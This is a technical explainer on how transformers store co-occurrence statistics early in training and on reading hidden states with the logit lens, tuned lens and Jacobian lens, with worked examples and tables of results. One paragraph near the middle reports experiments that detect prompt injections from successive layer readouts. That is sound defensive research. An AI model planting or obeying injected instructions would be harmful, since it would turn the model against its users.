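The first step of training adds this table, multiplied by the learning rate, to the output matrix. A model whose weights are all zero gives each of the three tokens a probability of 1/3. After "the", the correct probability of "cat" is 1/2, so the model's prediction is 1/6 too low. "The" is the current token in 2/3 of the examples, so the table's entry for "cat" after "the" is 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9.

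The *interchangeability mapping*, B^T B, compares the columns of this table. Two tokens score highly if the same tokens tend to come before them. "Cat" and "dog" score (1/9)(1/9) + (−1/9)(−1/9) = 2/81, while "cat" and "the" score −4/81, so the theory predicts that "cat" and "dog" are interchangeable. Half of their score comes from both following "the" and half from neither following "cat", although such shared absences matter much less in a large vocabulary.

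The *context mapping* Φ relates each token to everything that came before it. The text before "dog" is two thirds "the" and one third "cat". Averaging over the three positions in the example gives 2/9 for "the" and 1/9 for "cat". Subtracting each column's average leaves a score of 1/54 for "cat" as context for "dog". The bigram mapping gives the same pair −1/9, because "dog" never directly follows "cat". The context mapping can thus pick up links between words that are never adjacent.

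Im and colleagues computed these statistics for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and selected examples from each word's 30 strongest associations. The bigram mapping links "red" to "truck" and "ball", and the context mapping links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The interchangeability mapping links "happy" to "excited", but also to "sad", because it links words that fit the same slot in a sentence, as opposites often do.

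### Which matrix gets which statistic

The main theorem applies to a model with L layers that reads T tokens at a time. It assumes that the initial weights are very small random numbers, the learning rate η is at least 1/T, and L is at most √T/4. After s training steps, the weights in every layer are close to the forms below if sη is at most the smaller of 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L). The error is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the weights and these forms, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

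| Weights | Predicted form after s steps | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | sη B | 3s²η² |
| Value matrix | ½s(s−1)η² Φ^T B^T | 12s³η³ |
| QK matrix | c(s)η⁴ Q | 13s⁵η⁵T |
| Position weights | c(s)η⁴ Δ | 13s⁵η⁵T |

The output matrix plays the role of W_U and the value matrix that of an OV matrix. The factor c(s) grows roughly as s⁴/8.

The value matrix is easiest to interpret together with the output matrix that follows it. Their product is proportional to Φ^T B^T B. When the model attends to a token, this product raises the scores of tokens that tend to appear later in the same text, and of tokens interchangeable with them. For example, attending to "pond" would raise the scores of "fish" and of words that can replace "fish".

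Q is also built from the interchangeability and context mappings. For each passage, the calculation uses their product to score how strongly each earlier token predicts the token that came next. It assigns each score to the pair of the earlier token and the current one, then averages over the corpus. The QK matrix therefore directs attention to the tokens that help most in predicting what follows the current token. Δ does the same for distances between positions.

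The powers of s reflect the order in which the matrices start to change. With all weights at zero, only the output matrix receives a training signal on the first step, because the signal to the others passes through matrices that are still zero. The value matrix starts to change on the second step, and the QK matrix on the third. Bietti and colleagues found a similar order in a different model, where the output side learned before attention.

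The error bounds are much weaker for attention than for the output. In the main experiment, the model had three layers, read 200 tokens at a time and was trained with a learning rate of 0.005, so the theorem covers only the first five steps. At step five, the predicted output matrix is 0.025 B, with an error of at most 0.0019. For the QK matrix, the coefficient of Q is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the error is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

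The norm of Q can't exceed 1, so this bound would allow a QK matrix that looks nothing like Q. The same is true at every setting the theorem covers, because it requires a learning rate of at least 1/T. The actual error may be far below the bound, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### Results on children's stories

Im and colleagues trained the three-layer model on 65,536 excerpts from TinyStories, with the 3,000 most common words as its vocabulary. They compared the weights with the predictions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. Over 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps, the similarity stayed at or above 0.998 for every matrix. A version with a more realistic vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces gave almost the same result over ten passes.

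This is strong evidence that the formulas, including the one for attention, are right and hold long after the fifth step. But cosine similarity does not measure magnitude, so the experiment did not test whether the matrices grow at the predicted rates.

The model had probably learned very little by then. A second run used a learning rate of 0.05, which is too high for the theorem to cover even one step. The similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. Over those 100 passes, the loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210. The first, slower run would have got roughly as far in its 100 passes as the second did in ten.

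The researchers then removed the predicted component from one trained matrix at a time in the faster model and measured the loss again:

| Matrix changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| QK matrix, by layer | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Value matrix, by layer | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 |

Removing the predicted part of the output matrix made the model do worse than uniform guessing, while removing the predicted part of a QK matrix made almost no difference. Im and colleagues point out that this small effect fits the theory, in which the attention weights receive the smallest updates. It is also a reason for caution when reading QK tables, because a table can closely match the statistics of the text while having almost no effect on the model's predictions. Removing random components of the same size from the other matrices would have shown how much of the damage was specific to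 the predicted statistics.

### Early training in Pythia

Pythia-1.4B has MLPs, many heads per layer and hidden states much shorter than its vocabulary, so its weights can't be compared directly with the formulas. Im and colleagues instead fed the model each vocabulary token on its own and collected the hidden states at all 24 layers. For each layer, they calculated the similarity between every pair of tokens' hidden states and compared the results with the similarities predicted from 100,000 samples of web text. For attention, they averaged the QK matrices of a layer's heads and used the hidden states to convert the average into a token-by-token table.

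Early in training, the hidden states agreed very strongly with the prediction at every layer, and the attention weights did so at every layer except the first. Statistics from a second web corpus gave very similar results. Leaving out the MLP's contribution changed little except in the first layer, where the MLP seems to do what the value matrix does in the theory.

The theorem gives every layer the same form, so it can't explain why the match later weakened in the earlier layers first. The researchers examined the heads separately in three layers, and those in the middle one diverged from one another soonest.

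Im and colleagues' published comparison covers training steps 1 to 512. Pythia's full training ran for 143,000 steps, so even the drift they describe took place in the first half percent of training. Repeating the comparison on text with shuffled words would have been a useful control, to see how much of the agreement comes from word frequencies alone.

Feeding in one token at a time also removes all context, so this experiment did not examine hidden states from the middle of a passage. Its results support the association reading for weights early in training but do not show that a hidden state in a fully trained model is a list of token correlations.

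### Associations stored in the token vectors

The theory also simplifies the token embeddings. Im and colleagues' model has no trained embedding matrix. It represents each token as a vector with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else, so its hidden states are as long as the vocabulary. Bietti and colleagues used random embeddings and froze them. Neither model can store an association by moving two tokens' embeddings closer together, so everything it learns has to go into its other weights.

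Models with trainable embeddings can store associations in the embeddings themselves. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports on networks, including transformers, that memorised the connections in a graph. The learned embeddings reflected the overall shape of the graph, although the training data contained only individual connections. An associative memory would not need such embeddings, because it could store the connections in the weight matrices and leave the embeddings arbitrary. Nothing in the architecture, the optimiser or the training signal obviously explains why the embeddings reflected the whole graph.

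Co-occurrence counts can still explain some of this larger structure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies why language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. It builds on a refinement of Levy and Goldberg's result, in which word vectors with few dimensions keep only the strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors) of a table that closely approximates PMI.

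How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these frequencies, each month's row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place. The table's eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and plotting the slowest sine against the slowest cosine gives a circle. The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

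The researchers then deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together. The circle survived when the vectors were of moderate length. They think this is because the time of year affects how often many other words appear, so each month's place in the circle can be recovered from its links to those words. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect for the analogy in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The analogy persists even after all the word pairs in the relation, such as "king" with "queen", are removed from the corpus.

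These results support the idea that co-occurrence shapes a model's vectors, but they complicate the association reading. Two tokens can have closely related vectors even if they never appear together in the training text, so we can't infer from a strong link how often the pair occurred.

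## Reading hidden states with the output vocabulary: the logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens converts the hidden states from any run into scores over the vocabulary, so unlike Im and colleagues' single-token test, it can show what a hidden state contains partway through a passage. The logit lens does this with the model's own output weights, and the tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer.

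### The logit lens, step by step

The 2020 post *interpreting GPT* introduced the logit lens, which takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text, and pick a layer and a position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to the hidden state there, as if that layer were the last.
3. Multiply the result by W_U to get one logit per vocabulary token.
4. Rank the tokens by logit, or use a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.

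Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "red" with output vector (1, 0) and "Mars" with output vector (0, 1). The input is "The name of the red planet is", and the model's hidden state in a middle layer is h = (1, 0). Without normalisation, the logits are 1 for "red" and 0 for "Mars", which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the later layers add (−1, 1), the final state is (0, 1) and the model predicts "Mars".

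The post applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, a 48-layer model, running on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Readouts from the earliest layers were often nonsense. Later ones tended to be words of the right type and usually came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "an aut", the start of "an autoregressive", one early readout was "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor". This is good evidence that the readout reflects the model's processing, because very few of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary turn "aut" into a word.

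Most readouts are not tested so strictly. Any vector, even a random one, produces a ranked list of tokens. If a random vector's logits over GPT-2's vocabulary are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the top token typically gets a probability of about 1.3%, more than 600 times its share under a uniform distribution. One suggestive word near the top of a list is therefore weak evidence, especially after looking through dozens of layers and positions.

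A word's absence from the list is also weak evidence. In another of the post's examples, the text contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model had kept the information needed to copy the word, either at other positions or in a form that W_U does not convert into a high score for "plasma".

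### Choices that change the list

Normalisation changes the probabilities even in the two-token example. RMSNorm without trained weights turns (1, 0) into (1.41, 0), which raises the probability of "red" from 0.73 to 0.80. LayerNorm turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), which raises the probability to 0.88. Without normalisation, the probabilities also depend on the length of the hidden state, which varies between layers.

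Dividing a vector by a single number can't change how the tokens rank, but the trained parts of normalisation can. For example, trained weights of (1, 2) turn a hidden state of (3, 2), which favours "red", into (3, 4), which favours "Mars". LayerNorm's trained offset also shifts each token's logit by an amount that doesn't depend on the input. In GPT-2 this offset encodes how common each word is, so part of every readout reflects word frequency rather than the hidden state. It makes sense to keep the offset when asking what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer, and to leave it out when asking what the hidden state contains.

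Studies differ on this choice, and researchers sometimes don't notice the difference. The plots in the post *interpreting GPT* used normalised hidden states but left out the trained weights and offset. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a study of a multilingual model, cites the post as its reason for using hidden states from before normalisation. Its formula multiplies them directly by W_U.

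The logit lens's output also depends on whether the model ties its output vectors to its input vectors. GPT-2 ties them, so a logit lens applied before the first layer mostly returns the input token. If that token still ranks high in later layers, this may mean only that its original vector is still in the residual stream. In an untied model, the input token could be just as well preserved without appearing among the lens's top tokens.

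Results also depend on what one compares the readout with. At first, *interpreting GPT* used KL divergence to measure how far each layer's readout was from the final prediction. It found a huge jump after the first layer and concluded that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance and suggested comparing each layer with the input as well. Measured against the input, the jump was far smaller, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which looking only at the top token at each layer would have hidden.

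### Reading one component at a time

Direct logit attribution applies W_U to what a single attention head or MLP adds to the stream. Each of these additions is one term of the running sum that the logit lens reads after each layer (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026, *Surrogate Fidelity*). The table shows both methods for a small model with the "red" and "Mars" vocabulary, leaving out normalisation. The scores are the logit of "Mars" minus the logit of "red".

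| Component | Vector added | Direct logit attribution | Running sum | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Attention head | (−0.5, 1) | +1.5 | (0.5, 1) | +0.5 |
| MLP | (0, 1) | +1 | (0.5, 2) | +1.5 |

The logit lens shows that "Mars" overtakes "red" after the attention head. Direct logit attribution shows how much each component contributed to the final difference of 1.5.

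Because of normalisation, the contributions are not fully independent. Suppose another component adds (1, 1). Its direct attribution is 0, because it raises both tokens' logits equally. But it makes the final vector longer, so RMSNorm divides by a larger number, and the difference between the normalised logits falls from 1.03 to 0.63. Chlenski and colleagues call this the indirect effect. They plotted it for two models answering yes-or-no questions with individual sentences deleted from the prompt, and it was small in both.

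The logit lens can also decode a single component's output, passed through the final normalisation on its own. Rimsky (2023), in *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, did this for the attention and MLP outputs of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The attention output of layer 24 consistently decoded to words related to countries, even when the prompt had nothing to do with them. For "My favorite dish to eat is", it decoded to national and regional cuisines. For a prompt about pineapples, it decoded to Hawaii, although the model went on to write about eating the fruit fresh or cooking with it.

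These readouts don't show how much the layer contributes. Normalisation rescales every vector to a standard size, so a component that adds almost nothing to the stream can produce top-token probabilities as high as one that dominates it. Direct logit attribution normally divides by the size of the whole stream instead, which preserves the components' relative sizes.

The attention lens, which Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a decoder to convert an attention head's output directly into scores over the vocabulary. Decoders for all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 need about 5.6 billion trained parameters, about 45 times as many as the model itself has, according to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026).

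### The tuned lens

Using the logit lens amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the lens works badly for many models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the paper's example text. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, and the smallest version of Meta's OPT, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word.

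"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" gives two main reasons why the logit lens can fail. Later layers may add a similar vector on every input, which a readout from an earlier layer leaves out. Layers may also represent the same information differently. Hidden states often have a few entries that vary far more than the rest, and these entries can appear abruptly at a particular layer. Even with two such entries removed in Pythia 12B, the statistical patterns of the hidden states drifted steadily from layer to layer.

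The tuned lens corrects for both with a trained matrix A_l and a trained vector b_l for each layer l:

`logits = W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)`

Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It starts from the logit lens, with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, and adjusts them to make the lens's probabilities q match the model's final probabilities p. The quantity it minimises is the KL divergence, averaged over a large sample of text:

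`KL(p || q) = sum over tokens t of p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )`

In the two-token example, the logit lens gives "Mars" a probability of 0.27 and the model's final output gives it 0.73, so the KL divergence is 0.67 bits. A matrix that swaps the two coordinates would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) and reduce the divergence to zero.

Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses for models with up to 20 billion parameters, using about 65 million tokens of text per model. The tuned lens had consistently lower perplexity than the logit lens, meaning it gave higher probability to the tokens that came next. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Without further training, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna, a chatbot made from that model.

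The tuned lens also had much less bias, meaning the difference between a lens's average readout over a dataset and the model's average final prediction. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the comparison differed by only 0.0068 bits. If a lens consistently gives too much probability to certain tokens in early layers, a change in its readout from one layer to the next may be unrelated to the model's computation. But low bias alone doesn't show that a lens is reading the hidden state, because a lens that ignored it and always returned the average final prediction would have no bias.

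### When the correction skips a step

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, and its lower perplexity means that it does this better than the logit lens. This does not necessarily mean that it describes the hidden state more accurately.

Suppose a middle-layer state of (1, 0) always leads to a final state of (0, 1). The trained lens will list "Mars" at the middle layer. That would be correct if the middle layer already represents Mars in different coordinates, but misleading if it represents "red" and later layers compute which planet is red. Both cases produce the same training data, so training produces the same lens in either case.

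*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* makes a similar criticism. A lens fitted by regression learns what usually appears at the final layer when a concept is present earlier, including associations that the model has not yet computed. For the web-spinning prompt, such a lens might list "8" at a layer where the model has only computed "spider". Researchers would then miss the intermediate concept they were looking for. Avoiding this problem is one motivation for the Jacobian lens.

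A tuned lens can skip only some of the later layers' work, because an affine map can't reproduce most of their nonlinear computation. It can still learn simple associations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Belrose and colleagues found through interventions that directions important to the lens were usually important to the model too, but a direction for "red" would pass this test even if the lens decoded it as "Mars".

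The tuned lens is better than the logit lens for finding out how early one can predict a model's answer. The logit lens is less likely to show a later computation as if it had already happened, but it is more likely to give nonsense when layers use different coordinates.

### Larger models and disagreeing lenses

The main obstacle to using tuned lenses on larger models was the computing resources they required. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so each full matrix has 67 million entries. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced this to about one million trained numbers by restricting the matrix to the identity plus a correction of rank 64 or less. They also calculated the training objective from a selection of tokens to save memory. These changes let them train 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, covering hidden states and the inputs and outputs of attention and MLP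 layers.

The low-rank lenses matched the model's predictions almost as well as the full lenses, but the two types often produced different top tokens. On GPT-2 Small, they had the same top token 89% of the time at the last layer, 70% on average and only 57% at the first layer, even though both had the same training objective. The top word in a trained readout, especially from an early layer, may therefore depend on how the researchers built the lens.

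Pettyjohn and colleagues also compared lenses as tools for finding attention heads involved in toxic text. They ran each model on 200 toxic prompts and decoded every head's output at the last token. They then ranked the heads by how many of the top 50 decoded tokens were on a list of toxic words. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

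| Model | Logit lens and main trained lens | Pairs of trained lenses | Top five heads shared by logit lens and main trained lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.41 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.02 | no comparison | 5 |

Judging by the other columns, the fall from 0.73 to 0.02 may reflect noise in the ranking of heads rather than a failure of the logit lens in large models. Most heads produce few toxic words, so their order is largely noise, and they dominate a correlation over all heads. All five of the strongest heads still matched in the 70B model. The trained lenses did not agree closely with one another either. On the 8B model, the logit lens agreed with one trained lens about as well (0.27) as the two least similar trained lenses agreed with each other (0.26), although one of those two was not trained on attention outputs.

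The logit lens seems to produce more false positives in the larger model. It flagged about 408,000 toxic tokens, compared with 30,000 for the trained lens. The logit lens found nearly as many in the first half of the layers as in the second, while the trained lens found 72 times as many in the second half as in the first. Running the same count on harmless prompts would show how many of these tokens are related to the toxic text.

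How visible toxicity was in a component was also a poor guide to where to intervene. On the 8B model, toxicity was least visible in MLP outputs among the six kinds of component, but subtracting a toxic direction there reduced toxic text the most, by 34%. Pettyjohn and colleagues report a correlation of −0.43 between how visible toxicity was in a component and how much intervening there helped. With only six kinds of component, this correlation could easily be chance, but the MLP result alone shows that intervening can help a lot even where toxicity is hard to see.

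The tuned lens's advantage in detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input, has largely disappeared. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested detection using readouts from successive layers of Pythia 12B. The tuned lens was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most. In the 2026 experiments, on GPT-2 and Llama models, the logit lens was also nearly perfect on those five tasks, and Pettyjohn and colleagues suspect that the original gap was specific to Pythia. Detection may not need a vocabulary at all, since a method in the 2023 study that only measured how unusual a middle-layer hidden state was did as well as the tuned lens or better on nearly every task.

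### Do Llama models think in English?

The best-known application of the logit lens investigates which language a model uses internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, they gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of the English word "flower" at each layer.

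In the 70B model, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first 40 of the 80 layers. The English word then dominated until about layer 70, and the Chinese word took over in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar in the smaller models, and English also rose first when the output language was German, French or Russian.

Wendler and colleagues found that hidden states in the middle layers pointed largely away from the output vectors of all tokens, so most of their content did not affect the readout. They concluded that the model works with abstract concepts that happen to lie closer to English words, rather than that it translates into English, thinks, and translates back. Later papers have sometimes dropped this distinction. For example, *LinguaMap* (2026) cites the study as confirming that models like Llama-2 implicitly reason in English-based spaces.

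Even the claim that the concepts lie closer to English needs another check, because a long output vector can also raise a token's rank. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* raises this concern about similar results from the Jacobian lens. It suggests, without testing it, that English tokens may have longer vectors because they are more common.

The effect could be large. In Llama-2-70B, output vectors have an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and normalised hidden states have a length of about 90. Suppose that a hidden state has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the output vectors for both "flower" and its Chinese equivalent. If the vector for "flower" is one standard deviation longer, its logit is about 2.1 higher, which makes "flower" about eight times as probable even though the hidden state is equally close to both vectors in direction.

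A fixed difference in vector length can't explain why Chinese ranks above English in the last layers, but it could help explain why English ranks higher before that. Comparing only the vectors' directions would test this, as would tracking the same word in a third language to see whether English is special or whether any common language would appear.

Part of the apparent preference for English may come from the tokenizer, because a lens can list a concept as one word only if the vocabulary has a token for it. All the Chinese words in the study were single tokens, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were. When the task was to repeat a word, the detour through English was weakest for Chinese.

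Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would push it to report the final language and hide any other language the model used in between. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) found that in later layers, the logit lens gave more probability to English, while the tuned lens favoured the languages of the task. Each result could be a product of its method, but a third estimate, which classified the hidden states statistically instead of decoding them into tokens, also favoured the languages of the task. This is evidence against a strong version of the English hypothesis.

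Results from other methods suggest a more limited role for English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used networks that break a model's computation into sparse features, and found language-specific features mostly in the early and late layers. English had fewer features that were active across most of its text, which suggests that it serves as the default output language. The bias may not be specific to English, since the literature review in *I play of the cello* (2026) also reports evidence of bias towards other languages that are overrepresented in the training data.

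The strongest evidence for an English default comes from an experiment that did not use a lens. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took pairs of translation tasks in which Google's Gemma-3-4B did well on one and badly on the other. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. When the successful run was translating into English, copying its state at layer 16 of 34 switched most outputs to English. A state from a run on an unrelated sentence worked just as well. Information about the sentence itself began to transfer at layer 17, and the choice of a specific language other than English was settled only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order.

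This result shows that the middle layers carry an English signal that affects what the model writes, and it doesn't depend on the lengths of output vectors. The signal worked equally well when it came from an unrelated sentence, so it can't be an English draft of the answer. It acts more like a default setting for the output language, which later layers can change.

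## Readouts that account for the later layers: the Jacobian lens and its variants

The logit lens can give nonsense in the middle layers, and the tuned lens can list an answer before the model has computed it. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to avoid both problems. They calculate how a small change to a hidden state affects the final layer and average the result over many texts, instead of training a lens to match the model's predictions.

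### From a small change to a list of words

Adding a vector to the hidden state h_l at position t changes the final-layer states at position t and at later positions. If the vector is small enough, the change at position t' is very nearly the vector multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the rate at which the ith number of the final state at t' changes with the jth number of h_l.

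The Jacobian is different for every text and every pair of positions. The J-lens uses the average:

`J_l = average over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t`

`lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))`

If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

In the earlier vocabulary, "red" has output vector (1, 0) and "Mars" has output vector (0, 1). Suppose the later layers on average turn a small change along (1, 0) into an equal change along (0, 1), and vice versa. J_l then swaps the two coordinates. For a hidden state of (1, 0), the logit lens gives "red", while the J-lens first turns the state into (0, 1) and gives "Mars".

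A Jacobian computed on one text reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word and effects specific to that text. Averaging over many texts is meant to keep only the general tendency. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining.

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network, gives one row of the matrix at a time. For a model with 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, computing the matrix over 1,000 prompts therefore takes about 8 million backward passes. But the lens works with far fewer prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens built from ten prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts.

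The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 also departs from the formula by stopping the derivatives at the second-to-last layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noise to the lists, perhaps because that layer mainly adjusts the next-token probabilities. Other changes, such as holding the attention weights fixed or taking medians instead of means, had little effect on which concepts the lens found.

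### The J-space

Each token's J-lens vector is its row of W_U J_l. Apart from normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the hidden state. In the example, the vector for "Mars" is (1, 0) and the vector for "red" is (0, 1). The trained weights in the final normalisation can change the ranking, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) multiplies them into W_U before computing the vectors.

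A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its hidden states, so there are usually many ways to write a hidden state as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors. The J-space contains only the points that are weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually 25 or less.

With k = 1, the J-space in the example consists of two rays from the origin, one through (1, 0) and one through (0, 1). The state (3, 0.1) lies close to the first ray, but the nearest point in the J-space to (−1, −1) is the origin. Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace, because subtracting one of its points from another can give a point outside it.

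One can list the concepts in a hidden state by finding the point in the J-space closest to it. This usually gives less repetition than a ranked list, which may include several tokens with similar vectors. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, a typical hidden state contained about 25 J-lens vectors, counted until adding another improved the fit less than adding a random direction would. Together, these vectors explained at most a tenth of the hidden states' variance.

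### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The sets cover multi-step factual questions, questions in several languages, arithmetic, rhyming poetry, passages that evoke a concept without naming it, and misspelled words. The researchers applied each lens at one position in the prompt and checked whether the concept, always a single token, was among the top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the share of concepts found this way.

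They combined the results for different values of k by plotting pass@k against the logarithm of k and taking the area under the curve. A lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If k runs from 1 to 100, a lens that always ranks it tenth scores 0.5.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, narrowly on the multi-step questions and the evocative passages and by a wide margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the poetry and the evocative passages. In these two sets, the researchers applied the lenses at a line break or a full stop, where the next token has little to do with the concept.

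The order nearly reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output, did best at every depth. The J-lens did worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. A lens that predicts the output well can therefore be a poor choice for finding out what the model computes in its intermediate layers.

One of the multi-step questions has the answer "red", with "Mars" as the intermediate concept. The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but in earlier layers it gave fragments such as "valea". The tuned lens put "red" first from a little over a third of the way through the model, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers. The example in the previous section suggested that a trained lens might make this error.

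The blog article *J-Space* (2026) gives a small example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens listed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens listed "spider" only after layer 26. Because "webs" and "spider" are associated, this shows only that the J-lens gives a readable list at an earlier layer than the logit lens does.

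The pass@k test has a similar weakness because it counts only hits. Checking many layers gives a lens many chances to list the right word, so the test also needs prompts that don't involve the concept, to show how often the word appears anyway. In a separate experiment, Claude copied unrelated sentences, and the target concepts almost never ranked first unless the prompt had mentioned them. This suggests that false hits are rare at the top rank, but it doesn't show how often they appear at the lower ranks that pass@k also counts.

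### Early, middle and late layers

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts fall into three bands by depth. On Gurnee and colleagues' scale, which numbers the layers from 0 to 100, the readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they contain concepts that often persist from one position to the next. In the last few layers, they turn into predictions of the next token.

Several statistics change at roughly these boundaries. At the first, the scores become concentrated on a few tokens, the top token begins to persist across positions, and the J-lens vectors spread out from a small group of directions to fill most of the residual stream. At the second, the readouts' accuracy at predicting the next token rises steeply. But all these statistics come from the J-lens, so the first band could just be the layers that the lens reads badly.

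In one experiment that did not depend on the lens, the researchers replaced a country's input embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at some proportion. So something in the model does change near the first boundary, but the experiment doesn't show that earlier layers lack concepts that people could read as words.

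In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicts better because of its bias, a vector it adds to every state whatever the input is. Its trained matrix is almost the identity in these layers, so removing the bias made its readouts almost identical to the logit lens's. Its better score there is therefore not evidence that it extracts more information from the hidden state.

### Is the average Jacobian just a regression?

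Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as causal and the tuned lens as correlational. A lens fitted by regression, like the tuned lens, can pick up whatever the later layers usually compute from a concept. The J-lens uses derivatives instead. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains that a derivative measures the effect of a very slight increase in the concept, too small to set off much further computation.

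A simple case shows when this argument works. Let x be the strength of "spider" in a middle layer and y the strength of "eight" in the final layer. Suppose the later layers set y to 1 if x is above 0.5 and to 0 if it is below, and that x is 0 in half of the texts and 1 in the other half. The best straight line through these points has a slope of 1, so a lens fitted by regression lists "eight" whenever "spider" is present. But changing x from 1 to 1.01 leaves y at 1, and changing it from 0 to 0.01 leaves y at 0. The derivative is therefore zero in every text, so the J-lens does not list "eight".

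Now suppose that x follows a Gaussian distribution with the same mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.5). Most derivatives are still zero, but a few states fall right at the switch, where a tiny change to x flips y. The average derivative is now about 0.80, the same as the slope of the best-fitting straight line, so the average Jacobian is now a regression coefficient.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the same holds for hidden states with any number of dimensions. Let f(h) be the average of the present and later final-layer states, treated as a function of h, and let p(h) be the probability density of h. Under mild conditions, integration by parts gives

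`average of J_f(h) = −average of f(h) s(h)^T, where s(h) = gradient of log p(h)`

For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, s(h) is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this gives

`average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹`

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares regression of f(h) on h.

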